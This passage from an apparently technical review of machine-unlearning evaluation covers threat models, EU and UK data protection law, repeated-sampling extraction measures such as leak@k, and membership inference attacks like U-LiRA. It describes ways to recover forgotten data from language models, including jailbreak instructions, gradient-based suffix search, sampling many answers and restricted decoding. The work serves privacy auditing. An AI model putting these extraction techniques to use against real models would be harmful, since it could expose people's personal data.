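All eight percentages describe the same model. An evaluator who reports 19% as the worst case has assumed a well-informed and persistent attacker, but has averaged over patients, which hides the one most at risk. An evaluator who reports 20% has measured the risk to that patient, but has assumed that the attacker knows little and asks only once. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't compare them without knowing how much the attacker knows, how many times the attacker asks, and whether the result is an average over patients. The table also overstates the attacker's success, because the attacker would still have to recognise the right diagnosis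 among ten answers.

### Two threat models from 2026

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. Two papers from 2026 show how much threat models vary, and how the attacker a paper describes can differ from the one in its experiments.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, give an image model a separate memory that holds a numerical summary of each person's photographs. To make the model forget someone, the provider deletes that person's summary and briefly trains the model again on one other photograph of the person and the retain set. They test the method on faces, with tasks such as predicting age group.

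Fan and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit any image, sees the model's prediction scores, and tries to tell whether the forgotten person's photographs were in the training data. The attacker knows the general unlearning procedure but can't see the weights or the stored summaries. They leave out adaptive attackers, who would exploit the memory or the way the provider deletes from it. They also don't test whether someone could steal the summaries or reconstruct faces from them.

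They state these limits and claim only that the people are harder to detect under the attack they ran. But their attacker knows how the method works and doesn't use that knowledge, although they cite Hayes and colleagues and Naderloui and colleagues on how limited or non-adaptive attacks can give an incomplete picture of privacy. The gap matters because the memory is the new part of the system, and they treat the summaries as privacy-sensitive. Stealing the memory would also expose people who never asked the provider to forget them, since it still contains their summaries.

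The attack's success is measured by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC is an average, it can hide an attack that identifies a few people with certainty. If an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 forgotten people with certainty and can only guess about the other 990, its AUC is 0.505, which looks like near-perfect forgetting.

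Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe a different attacker, a user who rephrases questions to get forgotten content out of a model behind a programming interface. They run four kinds of attack on models that have unlearned TOFU authors:

- They reword the questions.
- They add jailbreak instructions, such as an order to answer without apologising.
- They run a set of membership tests.
- They search for a suffix, a string of 20 tokens which, when added to the question, makes the model give the right answer.

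On the smaller of the two models, the jailbreaks succeeded on 2.2% to 2.6% of questions, depending on the size of the forget set, compared with 50% or more for the weakest competing method. The suffix search succeeded on none of 25 questions for the smallest forget set and on two of 25 for each of the larger ones.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call all four attacks black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. But the suffix search follows gradients, and one of the membership tests measures their size, so both need the weights. The search also uses the correct answer as its target, which an ordinary user trying to learn that answer wouldn't have. This is reasonable for an audit, and it is more reassuring when an attacker with this much information fails than when a chatbot user does. However, the search was modest, at 200 steps per question, and a success would show only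 that a working suffix exists.

The two papers also disagree about what counts as leakage. Fan and colleagues count an AUC well above or well below 0.5 as a sign that membership is detectable, since an attacker can reverse a rule that is reliably wrong. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report membership scores of 88.4, 50.5 and 56.5 for their three forget sets and treat any score near or above zero as showing no leakage. *MUSE*, which introduced this kind of score, sets a target of zero. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that a high positive score nominally means excessive unlearning, but argue that their scores reflect clean forgetting because the models still do well on retained data.

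An attacker has no reason to care how well the model does on retained data. BLADE trains the model to be unsure about each next token of the forgotten text, and stops when the uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum. An adaptive attacker could look for text on which the model is unusually unsure. The high positive scores suggest this might work, although none of the four attacks was designed to do it.

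In a separate experiment, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and the whole forget set, and who trains the unlearned model on that set for one pass. BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with general usefulness, fell by 69% on average, which they list as a limitation of the method. The same training would also teach the facts to a model that had never seen them, so only the part of the fall that exceeds that model's would count as recovered memory.

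| | Fan and colleagues | Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, four attacks | Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Prediction scores | Text and probabilities, plus gradients in two cases | Weights |
| Part of the record held | Photographs to test | Questions, plus the answer in the suffix search | Whole forget set |
| Knowledge of the method | General procedure, not exploited | Not exploited | Not exploited |
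| Effort | No stated query limit | Two jailbreak prompts per question; 200 steps per suffix | One training pass |
| Result reported | Average over records | Averages over questions or records | Average fall in score |

None of the three columns contains an adaptive attacker or a figure for the most exposed person. *BLADE* uses a wider range of attacks, which makes its extraction results more informative but can't make up for entries that nobody varied.

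### The attacker in data protection law

European data protection law describes an attacker to assume. The EDPB's opinion takes its phrase about means "reasonably likely to be used" from Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the regulation's articles. Under the recital, whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on factors including cost, time, available technology and technological developments. The test concerns anonymity and not erasure, but it is the most developed official account of whom to defend against.

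The EDPB settles several of the entries above when it applies the test to AI models. It tells data protection authorities to consider someone who gets hold of the model directly, including people who were never meant to have it. A filter on the model's answers may stop a user from obtaining personal data without stopping someone who has the weights. An internal model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods.

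The EDPB also says the likelihood of obtaining personal data must be insignificant "for any data subject", so the standard has to hold even for the person most at risk. A jailbreak success rate of 2% wouldn't meet it if all the successes concerned the same person. Benchmarks that report only averages therefore can't show whether a model meets the legal standard, however strong their attacks are.

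The board lists membership inference, the reproduction of training data and reconstruction among the attacks to test, but says that passing such tests is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It also expects organisations to document who tested the model, when and how, and the threat model behind their safeguards, so a written description of the attacker is part of the evidence of compliance as well as good experimental practice. An authority that can't confirm from the documents that the safeguards work may conclude that the organisation has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

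Current guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires organisations to consider an attacker called a "motivated intruder". *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this person as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, libraries and public documents, and willing to question people who may know more. Examples include investigative journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and researchers trying to demonstrate weaknesses in anonymisation. For valuable data, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law. The ICO adopted the guidance in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection*.

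The ICO tells organisations to ask whether the intruder is after a specific person or a random one, and whether the intruder knows that the person is in the data. Nearly the same questions separate the prosecutor from the journalist. But the ICO wrote its guidance for releasing data, and doesn't specify whether a motivated intruder sees token probabilities or runs a suffix search. "Reasonably competent" could mean someone who types questions into a chatbot, or someone who downloads published attack code, which takes much less skill than inventing the attack. The second reading seems safer, particularly as the ICO counts generative AI tools among the intruder's resources.

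Both regulators limit how suspicious an organisation has to be. The ICO says that organisations need not consider purely hypothetical means of identification, and that an educated guess is not a disclosure of personal data even if it is right. If the hospital's model gives Anna's diagnosis once in 64 answers, and a model that never saw her letter does so just as often, her ex-husband has only a guess. An extraction probe that counts every correct answer as a leak would therefore be stricter than the guidance.

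### Whose means count

Recital 26 does not fully settle whether to judge identifiability from the position of the organisation holding the data or of anyone who might obtain it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The SRB passed some of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with names and other direct identifiers replaced. Some of the people who had commented complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte.

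According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may be unable to identify anyone from it. The relevant viewpoint depends on the circumstances. The SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the court judged that duty from the SRB's position, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them.

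The case involved neither AI models nor erasure. If courts applied the same reasoning to Anna's request, which also concerns her relationship with the organisation that collected her data, the attacker to assume might be the hospital. The hospital may still hold the original letters, the old model and full details of the unlearning method, so nearly every entry would be set to its strongest value. A company that only rents access to the model could argue for a much weaker attacker.

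In November 2025 the European Commission tried to settle the matter by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Barczentewicz (2026), who supported this part of the package, explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the new definition of personal data would have depended on whether the particular organisation holding the data could realistically identify someone. That would have removed many outside attackers from an evaluator's specification.

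The member states did not accept it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a leaked draft from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, dropped the new definition in February 2026. By May, according to Barczentewicz, only a recital remained, which said organisations would assess identifiability in light of their actual capabilities. EDRi (2026), a digital rights network, had objected even to a recital in an earlier draft. It argued that pseudonymised data often stays identifiable once several organisations share and combine their data, which assessing each holder separately could miss.

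The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Council will now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so for now evaluators should keep using the test in Recital 26.

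Another provision in the May draft would affect unlearning more directly. As Barczentewicz describes it, developers would have to erase sensitive data, such as health information, if they found that it had entered their training data incidentally. If erasure is impossible or manifestly disproportionate, for example because a model has memorised the data, they would instead have to protect it against further processing, inference or disclosure. An evaluator would then have to test whether anyone could extract or infer the data, and a model might pass even if its weights still contained it.

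## Testing extraction: one answer or many

Most unlearning benchmarks score only the greedy answer to each question, which makes them a weak test of extraction. Suppose the hospital's unlearned model has a 2% chance of opening its answer about Anna with her diagnosis, and a larger chance of opening with some other condition. The greedy answer will give the other condition every time. But if someone samples 128 independent answers, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.98¹²⁸, or about 8%, so the right diagnosis has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once. For an even chance, 35 answers are enough.

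These odds help only an attacker who can check answers. An attacker who can't must rely on the most likely answer, and greedy decoding is a fair test of that attacker.

### Earlier work on repeated queries

Researchers first measured this effect on models that had not undergone unlearning. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. They call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability that at least one of n sampled attempts reproduces the continuation is at least p. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ must be at least p, so n must be at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q). The evaluator can compute q without sampling any answers, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns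 to the 50 tokens. This works only for exact wording, because a model can state a fact in too many ways to sum their probabilities.

One example comes from Pythia 12B, an open language model. Greedy decoding reproduces the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. The correct 37th token is only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picks a different one and diverges from the text. Sampling reproduces all 50 tokens in 16.2% of attempts. On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from a smaller Pythia model, and sampling with enough attempts extracted 9.04%.

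Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk, for example when a chatbot allows each user only a few questions. If every token in a passage is the model's top choice, greedy decoding always produces the passage, even if sampling would rarely get all 50 tokens right. On the same emails, an attacker who wanted an even chance of extracting each passage needed more than 17 attempts per passage for sampling to recover as many passages as greedy decoding.

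Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, compute the probability of leaking each passage instead of reporting one rate for the whole set. They count a passage as leaked after X attempts if its probability of leaking on a single attempt exceeds 1/X. These counts are approximate, because a passage right at that threshold has only about a 64% chance of appearing in 30 attempts. With 30 attempts per passage, the greedy extraction rate understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14. Random decoding overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts, and within about 20 in all but one case.

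The separate probabilities also show that knowing more of a passage doesn't always help an attacker extract the rest. A longer prefix makes extraction easier on average, but when Tiwari and Suh varied the prefix from 10 to 50 tokens, between 33% and 41% of passages were easiest to extract at some intermediate length. An evaluator who gives the attacker as much of Anna's letter as possible is probably testing the worst case for the average patient, but may not be testing it for Anna. Trying several lengths takes little extra effort and makes it less likely that the evaluator will miss her worst case.

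Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, brought repeated sampling to unlearning tests. They tested a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Sampled answers still contained knowledge that seemed to be gone when they tested greedy answers. Because any sample is finite, they report a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest leak probability still compatible with the observed count at a chosen confidence level. This bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions, so the data could not rule out a leak rate of 10% on those questions, but they do not show that the rate was that high.

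They also sampled 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question and found pairs of methods with identical greedy scores but very different spreads of sampled scores. To make answers to forget-set questions vary less, they propose penalising entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. They also propose switching to greedy decoding whenever the model is confident. This works only while the provider controls the decoding, so it would not stop someone who has the weights.

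### The leak@k measure

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this approach assesses answers one at a time and does not measure how leakage grows as an attacker keeps asking. Their own measure, leak@k, is the expected highest score among k sampled answers to the same question:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is the score of one answer, from 0 to 1, on a measure such as ROUGE-L or entailment. If the score can only be 0 or 1 and each answer leaks (scores 1) with probability q, leak@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, the formula from Anna's example.

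The simplest way to estimate leak@k is to generate k answers and take the highest score. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. A steadier method is to generate n answers, with n larger than k, and average the highest scores from every group of k answers. In an invented example, if k is 2 and four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the six pairs have highest scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the estimate is 0.7.

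Nobody could list every group of 128 from 200 answers, but counting them is easy. Sort the scores from lowest to highest as s₁ to sₙ, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score sⱼ is the highest in its group when the other k − 1 members all come from the j − 1 answers below it, which happens in C(j − 1, k − 1) groups. The estimate is therefore

Σ sⱼ × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from j = k to n.

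In the example, the weights on 0.2, 0.5 and 1 are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the weighted sum is again 0.7. For yes-or-no scores with c leaks among the n answers, the sum simplifies to 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The estimator is unbiased because the answers are independent. Any k of them are statistically the same as k fresh answers, so the expected highest score in each group is leak@k, and so is the expected average of these scores over groups. The shortcut of substituting the observed frequency c/n for q in 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ gives figures that are too low on average, because the curve flattens as q rises.

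The estimate is stable over a whole benchmark. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the sampling 25 times on one model, the standard deviation at k = 128 was 0.0066. The estimate is much less reliable for a single question. With 200 answers, the estimate at k = 128 is 0% if none of them leaks and 64% if one does.

This matters for a prosecutor attacker, who is interested in one person. If none of 200 sampled answers reveals Anna's diagnosis, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the leak probability is 1.5% per answer, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who asked 128 times would have an 85% chance of learning her diagnosis. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the hospital would need about 7,500 answers without a leak. That is feasible for one patient, since Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 80,000 TOFU answers in ten minutes.

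### Temperature and top-p

Reisizadeh and colleagues used 400 TOFU questions about 20 invented authors, 100 questions about the MUSE news articles, and 200 questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They used a different model for each benchmark, with between one and seven billion parameters. They sampled 200 answers to every question at several combinations of temperature and top-p, and computed leak@k for k from 1 to 128.

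The top-p setting mattered more than temperature. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with k at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, but it rose clearly at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 1.

The SNP example from the first section helps explain why. "Leader" had a probability of 55% and "treasurer" 20%. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach 20%. "Leader" reaches that alone, so the model never writes "treasurer". A temperature of 0.2 with a top-p of 1 raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results. If the remaining 25% is spread thinly over many other tokens, "treasurer" keeps a probability of about 0.6%, which gives a better than even chance of a leak over 128 answers. On the *MUSE* articles both settings increased leakage, though top-p still had the larger effect.

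An evaluator testing a chatbot with fixed sampling settings should use those settings. An attacker with access to the model's weights, or to an API that lets users choose the settings, will choose their own, so a test at a low top-p is weak evidence of what they could extract.

The WMDP results show how the answer format can undermine the measure. WMDP questions have four options, so someone guessing at random each time would be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. The study tested a model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent that penalises the model according to how probable it finds the forget-set text compared with the original model. The NPO model scored 26% for every k. The score stayed flat because the model was damaged. When offered a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose it 94% of the time,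 and when asked to write freely it produced gibberish.

### What a stable average can hide

On TOFU, sampling many answers and averaging their scores does little to catch the problem, because the average is almost the same as the greedy score. For the NPO model, 19.0% of greedy answers leaked, compared with 20.5% of sampled ones.

Those two figures conceal large changes in opposite directions. Of the 400 questions, 324 were safe under greedy decoding and 76 leaked. With sampling, the average leak rate on the 324 safe questions rose from 0 to 10.7%. On the 76 others it fell from 100% to 62.4%, because sampling sometimes missed an answer that greedy decoding always gave. The changes nearly cancel out:

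0.81 × 0.107 + 0.19 × 0.624 = 0.205

The rise helps an attacker who keeps asking, and the fall hardly matters because a question that leaks in 62% of answers will almost certainly leak within a few attempts. NPO's leak@128 was 0.745, or about 298 of the 400 questions. At most 76 of those had leaked under greedy decoding, so at least 222 were among the 324 that a greedy test would have passed.

Sampling can expose these answers because the first revealing token is often the main obstacle. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked a model about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. In the answers that leaked, the "4" after the pound sign had an average probability of 0.18, and the last digit 0.86. These averages come from only two leaked answers, but Tiwari and Suh found the same pattern in thousands of names of people, places and organisations. The last token of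 a four-token name was 5 to 10 times as probable as the first.

### How much leakage NPO removed

Some of the 298 leaks would have happened anyway, because a model can guess. The table gives Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU results by entailment score, with temperature and top-p both at 1 for the sampled answers. They did not report greedy scores for the last two methods.

| Model | Greedy answer | One sampled answer (k = 1) | Best of 128 (k = 128) |
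|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | – | 0.049 | 0.602 |
| RULE | – | 0.001 | 0.041 |

NPO scores 0.745, but the retrained model scores 0.622 just by guessing about the invented authors, given 128 attempts. The difference is 0.123, so unlearning appears to have failed on about 49 of the 400 questions, rather than the three quarters that NPO's score alone would suggest.

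Leakage above the retrained model's score is the part that unlearning could be expected to remove. The share that a method actually removed is

(original − unlearned) / (original − retrained).

For NPO, this is 0.082 / 0.119, or 69%, with one sampled answer, and 0.141 / 0.264, or 53%, with 128, so the weaker single-answer probe makes NPO look more successful. The usual benchmark test also uses one answer per question, but it uses greedy decoding, which gives 59%, so a single sampled answer is not a substitute for it.

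Part of the fall from 69% to 53% occurs because Leak@k cannot exceed 1, so the scores of all the models, including the original, get closer together as k grows. If every question leaked at its model's average rate, NPO's share would fall from 69% at one answer to 57% at eight with no change to any of the models. For NPO with the entropy penalty, the share instead rises from 35% to 46%. An evaluator should therefore calculate the share at the number of attempts specified for the attacker, rather than treat the figure at k = 128 as the true one.

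The entropy penalty did not help in this test, and the model with it leaked slightly more than plain NPO at both ends of the range. Competitors of Scholten and colleagues ran the test on a different model, with the temperature fixed at 1, so it leaves out the original method's switch to greedy decoding.

Taking the highest of many scores also magnifies the effect of the scorer's mistakes. If the entailment model wrongly accepted 0.5% of answers at random, it would accept at least one of 128 answers for 47% of questions, even if the model being tested had leaked nothing. Such errors would also raise the retrained model's score, which is another reason not to interpret 0.745 on its own. Reisizadeh and colleagues found similar patterns when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, so the overall trend doesn't depend on a single scorer.

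### Scoring below the retrained model

BLUR-NPO, which gives the forgetting and retention goals different priorities during training, scores below the retrained model at k = 1 and k = 128. So does LoUK, another unlearning method. By the formula above, both removed more than 100% of the removable leakage. This supports the output claim, but the equivalence claim fails because their scores differ from the retrained model's.

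A model that scores below the retrained model can cause problems in use. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) gives the example of a bank that wants a model to forget the 2008 financial crisis, to test how the model would have made decisions beforehand. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model that has unlearned too much would put it lower, and the test would be misleading.

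LoUK's scores also show why testing at one value of k is not enough. With one sampled answer, LoUK scores 0.049, less than a third of the retrained model's 0.169. With 128, it scores 0.602, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.622. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise this growth with a curve, leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ), where a smaller γ means slower growth. LoUK's γ is 0.141, slightly better than the retrained model's 0.155. However, the fitted curve predicts a score of only 0.52 at k = 128, well below the measured 0.602. The curve does not capture how LoUK's leakage accelerates, so an evaluator who used it to extrapolate to a more persistent attacker would underestimate the risk.

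RULE, the paper's own method, has by far the lowest scores. It starts from an ordinary unlearned model and samples 20 answers to each forget-set question. It then adds the leaking answers to the forget set, trains the model again, and repeats the cycle three times. This takes about two hours on TOFU, and the resulting model answers retain-set questions slightly better than the original.

The TOFU result overstates RULE's benefit, however, because RULE trains on the same 400 questions that the test uses and selects leaking answers with the same entailment score. On the *MUSE* news articles, RULE trained on separately generated questions that did not overlap with the test, and the improvement was much smaller. RULE lowered a BLUR-NPO model's score at k = 128 from 0.79 to 0.68, but the score at k = 1 rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the score on retained questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

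RULE's very low score on TOFU could itself help an attacker recover the forgotten answers. A model that has never seen the data guesses the right answer at least once in 128 attempts for 62% of questions. RULE's model does so for only 4%, so it has learned which answers to avoid. Where a question has only a few plausible answers, an attacker could ask it many times and look for the plausible answer that never appears. The study does not test this attack.

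### Follow-ups in 2026

A single greedy answer may not be enough for a developer choosing between methods, because the ranking of methods can change with the number of samples. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the ranking stays nearly the same whatever the number, but a later paper from the same group, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, gives a clear counterexample on TOFU. The counterexample includes RMU, which unlearns by pushing the model's internal activations on forget-set text in a random direction.

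| Model | Single-answer score | Best of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 |

RMU looks slightly better than NPO when the test samples one answer, but with 64 answers it leaks more than the original model did before unlearning. An evaluator who compared only single answers would have picked the wrong method against a persistent attacker. NPO and its simplified version, SimNPO, also swap places, though by a small margin.

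PARS, the paper's own method, trains the model against a decoder that tries to read the forgotten content from the model's internal activations. It does best in both columns, but the table has no retrained model, so we can't tell from it alone how much of the 73.7 is guessing. In the earlier study, which used the same model and forget set, the retrained model scored 56.5 at k = 64. The original model's scores in the two studies agree to within 0.1 points, so it is reasonable to compare their results, which suggest that PARS still leaks more than retraining would.

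Merchant and Levy, who are not part of that group, use leak@k with a retrained model as the target. For TOFU, their method uses two small models, one trained on all the data and one on the retain set alone. The difference between their scores for each possible next token estimates how the forget set changed the predictions, and the method adds a multiple of that difference to the large model's scores. They then train the large model to imitate the corrected output, so it no longer needs the small ones. On the questions they tested, this final version matched the retrained model under repeated sampling, as the equivalence claim requires. The method still requires retraining a small model without the forget set.

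Repeated sampling has become a routine test. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes the (n, p) measure, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that do not generate text from left to right. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a new benchmark, includes plain sampling among its standard methods for recovering unlearned knowledge.

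An evaluator can also strengthen a probe without sending more queries. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests unlearned models with restricted greedy decoding, which considers only the probabilities of tokens relevant to the private attribute. For a phone number, for example, the prober could ignore every token that isn't a digit, including those that begin a refusal. With one unlearning method, only 3% of the information remained forgotten under this probe, although NPO held up comparatively well. An attacker who can see token probabilities may therefore need only one well-chosen query where a chatbot user would need many, and an evaluator who counts only queries will miss that difference.

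## Testing membership: one rule for all records or one for each

An attacker who sees a model's probabilities can also test the membership claim. Unlearning papers have mostly run this test as a population attack, which applies one decision rule to all records, such as flagging every record on which the model's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. A per-example attack uses a separate rule for each record. It is stronger because some records are much easier to predict than others, whether or not the model trained on them.

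Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the hospital's model ever trained on each of two discharge letters, and scores the model's confidence in each one. In this invented example, a routine letter scores 4 on average in models that never saw it, and 5 in models that trained on it and then unlearned it. Anna's letter describes an unusual illness, and its averages are 0 and 1. Around each average, scores vary from model to model, following a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

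If the attacker flags any letter that scores above 4.5, it judges the routine letter correctly about 84% of the time. But Anna's letter almost never scores that high, so the attacker almost always judges it unseen. If the letter is equally likely to be seen or unseen, that judgment is right about half the time, and the average for the two letters is about 67%. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same average with the letters swapped, and no other single threshold does better. An attacker that uses 4.5 for the routine letter and 0.5 for Anna's is right 84% of the time on both, which doubles the average advantage over guessing from 17 percentage points to 34.

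The accuracy gap between one rule for all records and one for each grows with the number of records. If the hospital had ten letters with average scores spaced four points apart, a single threshold would suit only one of them, and accuracy would fall to about 53%. A rule with several thresholds could handle ten letters, but not thousands whose scores overlap. The same score would be typical of one letter after unlearning and of another that the model never saw.

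### How U-LiRA works

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues published LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which tests whether a model trained on a given record. Hayes and colleagues adapted it into U-LiRA, which tests whether a model trained on the record and then unlearned it. The attack on one record has four steps:

1. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the model under attack. Some train on the record and then unlearn it by the provider's method, and others never see it.
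2. The attacker notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label and rescales it to log(p / (1 − p)). Confident models produce probabilities bunched just below 1, and rescaling spreads them out, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The rescaled scores also tend to follow a normal curve.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores from models that unlearned the record, and another to the scores from models that never saw it.
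4. The attacker gets the record's score from the target model and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. This is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the attacker concludes that the model once trained on the record.

Suppose the routine letter scores 4.8 in the hospital's model. At 4.8, the curve centred on 5 is 3.3 times as high as the curve centred on 4, so the attacker puts the probability that the model unlearned the letter at 3.3 / 4.3, or 77%. If the curves are accurate, no other test based on this score can identify more forgotten records at the same false-alarm rate.

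Normal curves do not always fit the scores well. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the forgotten scores fall into two clusters but have nearly the same mean and spread as the unseen scores. U-LiRA was right only about 58% of the time. Accuracy rose to nearly 80% when they replaced the normal curves with kernel density estimates, which follow the shape of the actual scores. On one real photograph, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. Hayes and colleagues add that anyone could reshape a model's scores into two clusters without retraining it, so an evaluator should plot the shadow scores before trusting a failed attack.

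### The image and language experiments

For their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs. Each classifier then unlearned 40 different forget sets of 200 photographs from a single class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method. Half of these served as shadow models and half as targets. Each of the 5,000 photographs in the class had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never been trained on it.

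U-LiRA was compared with the best population attack found in the unlearning literature. The population attack learns a rule from the target model's outputs on half of the forgotten and unseen photographs, then applies it to the other half. This gives it an advantage over U-LiRA, which has to learn everything from shadow models.

Before unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. The two most successful unlearning methods were SCRUB, which trains the model to disagree with the original model on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set, and the sparsity method, which trains on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. After these methods, the population attack was right less than 55% of the time, which would normally count as near-perfect forgetting. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the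 population attack's. If the population attack had scored exactly 55%, U-LiRA would have scored 60% to 65%.

Those averages don't show how much the result for a single photograph can depend on chance. For one photograph, the researchers trained 100 target models that differed only in the order of the training examples, and applied unlearning to the photograph in each. U-LiRA judged the photograph unseen in ten of them. An evaluator who had attacked only one of those ten would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had worked for that photograph.

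The second experiment used PaLM 2, a Google language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 they had made up. The made-up ones comprised 100 strings of random characters, 100 private facts (such as a named person's salary) and 100 false answers (such as that the moon is made of cheese and cardboard). They then made the model unlearn one group at a time, using either gradient ascent or further training on the retain set.

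U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at around 80% or higher for the private facts and the false answers, however long the unlearning continued. The population attack did much worse and would again have suggested that the data was gone. This was a hard test for the unlearning methods because the researchers had first checked that the model could recite all 300 responses. U-LiRA was also fairly modest here, with only ten shadow models of each kind.

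### Forgetting too much

The random strings behaved differently. After two passes of further training on the retain set, their scores overlapped with those from models never trained on them, and the attack's accuracy dropped sharply. Accuracy rose again from the third pass and was back to its level before unlearning by the tenth, because the model now gave the strings so little probability that they stood out from strings it was never trained on. This is over-unlearning, which also gave one method its very poor membership score on the *MUSE* news articles. U-LiRA detects it because the curve of scores for forgotten records can lie on either side of the curve for unseen ones.

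Stopping at the right moment is difficult because records reach it at different times. Most methods decide when to stop from the forget set as a whole, for example when the model's accuracy on it matches its accuracy on similar unseen data. By then the model may have unlearned some records too little and others too much. Hayes and colleagues tried stopping separately for each random string, leaving it out of further updates once its probability fell below the average for models that had never seen it. U-LiRA's accuracy still exceeded 75%. The excluded strings kept becoming less likely, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to any random string.

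### Harm to the records that stay

Hayes and colleagues found that every unlearning method they tested made some photographs in the forget set easier to identify. People in the retain set, who had not asked for their data to be deleted, fared worse. SCRUB and the sparsity method each made more than half of the retained photographs easier to identify, and gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set did so for nearly 70%. These shares include photographs that became only slightly easier to identify.

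The likely cause is that these methods train the model further on the retain set, which can make it memorise those records further. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record, in this step. An evaluator who attacks only the forget set would miss the problem.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect even for exact unlearning. On CIFAR-10, a simple population attack recognised 80.3% of the retained photographs as training data before the deletion and 90.9% after retraining. These figures don't include false alarms, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more photographs as training data in general. If the effect is real, though, the retrained model is not a harmless standard, because retraining can make it easier to tell whose data was kept.

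### Which records to attack

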